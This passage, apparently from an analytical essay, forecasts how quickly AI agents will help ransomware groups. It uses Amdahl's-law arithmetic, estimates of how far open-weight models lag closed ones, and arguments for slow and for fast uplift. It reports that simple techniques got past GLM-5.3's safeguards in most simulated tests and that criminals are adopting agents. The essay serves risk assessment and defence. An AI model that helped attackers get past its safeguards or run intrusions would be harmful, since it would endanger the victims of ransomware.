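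Murray and colleagues estimate the added risk when AI is "fully used by all threat actors in the scenario", so their figures include no adoption lag. They also assume that attackers have complete access to the AI model's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't respond, and they warn readers not to treat the figures as forecasts. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the AI model's safeguards. A forecaster could add a similar factor for adoption.

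The model's baseline uses recent attack data and assumes that AI gave attackers negligible help at the time. Black Basta's few recorded uses of ChatGPT support that assumption. The simulated experts never named an increase in attempts as the main source of extra risk, citing a higher chance of getting caught and a lack of servers. The Rhysida affiliate's mass scanning and the campaign against online shops suggest that they underestimated this source.

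*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the method, describes reliance on two benchmarks as probably the method's main limitation. Some experts objected that a test task had little to do with the attack step they were judging. The team is working on adding simulated networks and records of models at work. Session logs from attackers' own servers would also be useful, because they show how often real operators fail.

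An earlier estimate of uplift was small. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), seven experts answered every question about how much AI would help someone develop and deploy malware, and their answers implied that the models of the time might add 5–10% to the likelihood of success. Nobody has measured that likelihood among real criminals, so the estimate remains untested.

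Other researchers account for partial adoption. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* treats attackers' capability separately from their willingness to cause the damage. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, the extra damage from data-destroying worms (programs that spread by themselves) would plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. This is easier to use than a model that assumes universal adoption, because readers who think a quarter is too high can dispute that figure. But it leaves open how long attackers would take to reach a quarter.

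### What happens when AI speeds up part of an attack

Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of work and agents make 30 of those hours go ten times faster. Those 30 hours shrink to three and the other 70 stay the same, so the attack takes 73 hours and the group works about 1.4 times faster. If agents can speed up 80 hours the same way, the attack takes 28 hours and the group works about 3.6 times faster.

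In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work *s*-fold, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The part that AI doesn't touch sets a ceiling. With *p* = 0.3, even an infinitely fast agent would make the group only 1.43 times faster, and with *p* = 0.8 the limit is five times.

If only a fifth of groups adopt agents, the effect on the total is much smaller. The table assumes a tenfold speed-up and that adopters use the time they save to attack more victims.

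| Share of work sped up | Gain for an adopting group | Rise in all attacks if a fifth of groups adopt | Rise if that fifth already carried out half of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 7% | 18% |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 16% | 41% |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 51% | 129% |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 118% | 295% |

Which groups adopt agents therefore matters as much as how many do. If a survey found that 20% of groups used agents, a forecaster could infer little from it without knowing how large those groups were.

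The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the agent. If an operator in the 80% case needs 20 hours to review its work, the attack takes 48 hours instead of 28, and the gain falls from 3.6 times to about 2.1. SOCRadar's operator, who reviewed every step, probably lost much of the gain this way. Agents may also succeed less often, and doubling the number of attempts gains nothing if each is half as likely to work.

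The share *p* should measure scarce labour rather than elapsed time. If an agent searched the victim's computer with a tenth of the labour on Silent Ransom Group's two-person calls, each call would last as long as before, but the same staff could handle about 1.8 times as many calls, provided that the people who used to search files could learn to talk to lawyers. Otherwise, the number of good callers would still limit how many calls the group could make.

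Nobody has measured *p* for a ransomware group. It was probably close to 1 in the attacks on online shops, where agents found and exploited the flaws. It is lower for ransomware, where people still choose victims, negotiate and launder the money.

More attacks may not bring attackers more money, although victims still have to repair the damage. In the table, the number of attacks rises by 51% if a fifth of groups speed up 80% of their work. The number of ransomware victims rose by almost as much in 2025, but payments per claimed victim fell by nearly 40%.

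### Adding the model lag to the adoption lag

Safeguards seem to delay criminals' access to the strongest commercial models, but they protect less once someone publishes a comparable model for download. The strongest downloadable model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

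AISI's July estimate of the lag for hacking skill is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested older models and used different tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for general ability since January 2026, so attackers seem to wait a little longer for hacking skill than for other abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, though these researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model with stronger safeguards.

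A forecaster can add the adoption lags from the leaks and server logs to Epoch AI's estimate. The table counts from the day a closed model first has a new ability.

| Attacker | Wait for a model | Adoption lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already uses agents and can overcome a commercial model's refusals | None | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 6 weeks |
| Already uses agents but needs a downloadable model | 6–7 months | Up to 6 weeks | 6 to 8½ months |
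| New to agents, as quick as the extortionist Anthropic caught in 2025 | 6–7 months | Up to 6 months | 6 to 13 months |
| New to agents, as slow as the ransomware affiliates of 2026 | 6–7 months | 14–20 months | 20 to 27 months |

The six weeks come from The Gentlemen's first mention of an uncensored model, which doesn't show that the group used one. But an attacker with a working agent and written procedures only has to change the model behind it, which would take minutes with a service such as OpenRouter.

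The longest totals are probably too long. Part of the 14–20 months was spent waiting for agents to become good enough, so adding the wait for a model counts some of the delay twice. Newcomers in 2027 will also have better software and more examples to copy than affiliates had in 2026.

Safeguards and restricted releases gain time mainly against attackers who can't get past them. AISI describes the gap between closed and downloadable models as time for defenders to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the Five Eyes warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking ability away from malicious users. The two views are compatible because a six-month delay is still useful if defenders use it to prepare.

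### The case for slow uplift

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

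The essay is about society in general, but its argument also applies to ransomware. An agent can immediately check whether a password works, but it has no quick way to check which stolen document will most frighten a law firm's partners, or whether a negotiator is bluffing. If attackers automate only the work that agents can check quickly, *p* stays well below 1 however good the agents become.

Conti's unused Carbon Black licence supports the point about organisation. Hughes and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect slow change. It usually takes a long time to adapt new technology to local conditions, and criminals have less help with this than ordinary start-ups. They have no outside investors, few reliable ways to share what they learn, and no protection for promising ideas against predatory rivals. Hughes and colleagues also think that many criminal businesses stay small because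 the dull work of administration, customer management and turning proceeds into cash is hard to automate.

The distrust seen in the leaks and on the forums slows adoption further, and a session log is evidence against the person who made it. Many attackers also have little need for new tools. Sanabria (2026) writes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that flaws several years old still keep opportunistic attackers "well fed", and that he had seen no rise in attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker.

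People who expect fast uplift can answer that most of this evidence comes from large groups or from the years when AI tools were mainly chatbots. Conti needed managers and intermediaries to buy a tool, but an affiliate can install a coding agent alone. Black Basta's members had to work out what to ask ChatGPT. An experienced intruder can instruct an agent much as they would already instruct a junior colleague, so they have to change less about how they work.

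Distrust also gives criminals a reason to use agents. A hired hacker can steal from the group, quarrel over pay or leak the chats. An agent leaves logs, but it has no grudge that would lead it to publish them. In 2026, forum members were already giving agents much of the dull administrative work that Hughes and colleagues identify. Sanabria himself expects that criminals would adopt AI quickly if it could carry out an entire attack.

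That last step is still a large one for ransomware. Most operators on the exposed servers were experienced, and they still chose the targets and corrected mistakes. Their logs show that one skilled person can adopt an agent without an organisation behind them, but not what happens when someone without that skill tries.

### The case for fast uplift

The strongest argument for fast uplift, which draws on the last column of the bottleneck table, is that skilled groups adopt first and do a large share of the damage. The Gentlemen alone claimed a tenth of all ransomware victims in the first months of 2026. If a few brands of that size used agents well, the total number of victims would rise quickly even if most groups changed nothing.

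Ransomware-as-a-service could then spread the benefit to everyone else, as it did with The Gentlemen's tools for disabling security software. A core team could shorten the adoption lag for dozens of affiliates at once by adding an agent to its website.

Agents also do work that groups have struggled to find people for, such as the testing that Aur0ra probably gave to AI. Prices are falling too. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and $85 with the closed models it compared. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet sent to users. Black Basta's leader once passed on an offer of a single exploit, for a different kind of product,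 at $200,000.

There is some evidence that attackers are moving in this direction. In August 2026 researchers at the security firm Dream reported that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That autumn a wave of critical flaw disclosures, which some called "Black October", led Lambert (2026) to ask in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* whether the dangers of AI hacking had begun to materialise. But the disclosures are reports of flaws rather than attacks, and defenders may have found many of those flaws with the same models. Lambert thinks overstretched response teams may be a sign that the system is working.

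Supporters of the slow view have a good reply to the argument about services. No leak or server shows a core team supplying agents to its affiliates. Aur0ra came closest when it passed its AI-tested technology to associates, but that was a finished product, not an agent. A tool that disables security software does the same job on every network, whereas an agent needs instructions for each victim and someone able to judge its work. A core team that hosted the agent would have to pay for the models and would hold every affiliate's logs in one place, where one break-in or police raid could expose them all.

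The core team wouldn't need to host anything, though. Other attackers could use the Rhysida affiliate's notes and rules for an agent the way Conti's recruits used the group's manual. Someone could share such files with other affiliates for free, and each could run the agent on a private account. This is the most plausible way for agents to spread to less skilled attackers, and it would leave little trace on the forums.

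It would still not supply callers, negotiators or victims willing to pay. DeGrazia and her guests agreed that the basic protections against agents are the familiar ones, such as patching quickly and running software that detects intruders, although defenders will have less time to react.

The slow case fits 2023 to 2025 well. The fast case better describes skilled affiliates since the spring of 2026, who went from trying agents to relying on them without waiting for any group to reorganise. The remaining disagreement is about everyone else and whether more attacks will bring in more money.

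### Observations that would favour each view

Counts of ransomware victims, reported software flaws or published cases of criminals using AI won't establish whether AI agents give attackers uplift, because each can rise for other reasons.

Finding the same agent instruction files on the servers of otherwise unconnected affiliates would be better evidence of fast uplift. So would a fall in the number of instructions a person types per ransomware victim, towards the 7.5 per session of the online shop campaign. If agents make it much easier to break into companies, access brokers should also have to cut their prices, which are visible on forums. If total payments rose along with the number of victims, that would suggest agents had eased the bottleneck on income.

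A new leak covering late 2026 or 2027 would be evidence of slow uplift if it showed only one or two members regularly using agents while colleagues complained about a shortage of staff. Other evidence would include steady wages and demand for skilled intruders, and attackers still relying on old flaws and stolen passwords after new exploits had become cheap to make.

The lag table also implies dates that can be checked. Closed models made one of their largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. Newcomers should be routinely using downloadable agents that capable by about May 2027 if they move as fast as the extortionist of 2025, or by some time between December 2027 and July 2028 if they move at the pace of the 2026 affiliates.
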